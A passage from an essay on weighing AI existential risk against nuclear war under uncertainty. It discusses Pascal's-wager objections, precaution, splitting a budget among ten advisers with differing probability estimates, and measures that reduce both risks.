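Narayanan and Kapoor compare some arguments of this kind to Pascal's wager, which holds that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs everything else. By the same reasoning, if human extinction is bad enough, a very small probability of it would justify almost any policy. Treating extinction as infinitely bad would also not help the government rank its two risks, because 0.1, 0.5 and 30 percent of infinity are all infinite.

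The ten-adviser calculation avoids this problem, because the value of survival cancels out and the probabilities are not tiny. The comparison with Pascal applies better to someone who would take money from hospitals because of a one in a billion chance of extinction.

Precaution is also hard to apply when every option has dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, while many of the people they criticise think that failing to restrict it would, so a rule against taking any chance of disaster would forbid both restricting AI development and leaving it unrestricted.

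One way round this is to ask for stronger evidence when a policy is more costly and harder to undo. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly think forecasts need less justification when governments use them for lower-stakes decisions, such as preparing for economic disruption. By that standard, two alarmed advisers out of ten could justify paying for safety research, but not permanently banning advanced AI.

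### Dividing the money

Maximizing expected value is a reason to divide the money between risks only if spending on each risk has diminishing returns. If every doubling of spending removes the same proportion of a risk and little has been spent so far, the best division is proportional to the probabilities. The ten advisers' mean estimates would then give AI 92 percent of the money and nuclear war 8 percent.

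The government could instead let each adviser control a tenth of the budget. The eight sceptics would each give AI about 17 percent of their share and the two alarmed advisers about 98 percent, so AI would get a third of the total. This limits the influence of extreme answers, because exaggerating wouldn't give an adviser control of more money. But if 20 percent is the right credence in the high estimate, a third of the budget is far too little for AI.

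A commenter on the forum version of *The best cause will disappoint you* defends limits of this kind, preferring GiveWell's "cluster thinking" to a single long calculation with a correction at the end. Cluster thinking considers several separate lines of argument without letting any one dominate, and the commenter notes that successful prediction systems in most fields work this way. The method protects against a mistaken argument, but it would also limit the influence of a correct argument that most advisers had failed to understand.

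The government could also look for measures that reduce more than one risk. Keeping AI systems out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons makes sense whether someone fears nuclear war, AI or both. Screening orders for synthetic DNA would make it harder to build a dangerous pathogen, with or without AI.

But such a measure has to be nearly as effective against each risk as one aimed at that risk alone. The same money could otherwise remove a tenth of a single risk. The eight sceptical advisers would prefer the shared measure to spending on nuclear war only if it removed at least 8.3 percent of each risk, and the two alarmed advisers would prefer it to spending on AI only if it removed at least 9.8 percent of each. A weaker measure could still be worth funding if the ten advisers have to agree and would otherwise approve nothing.
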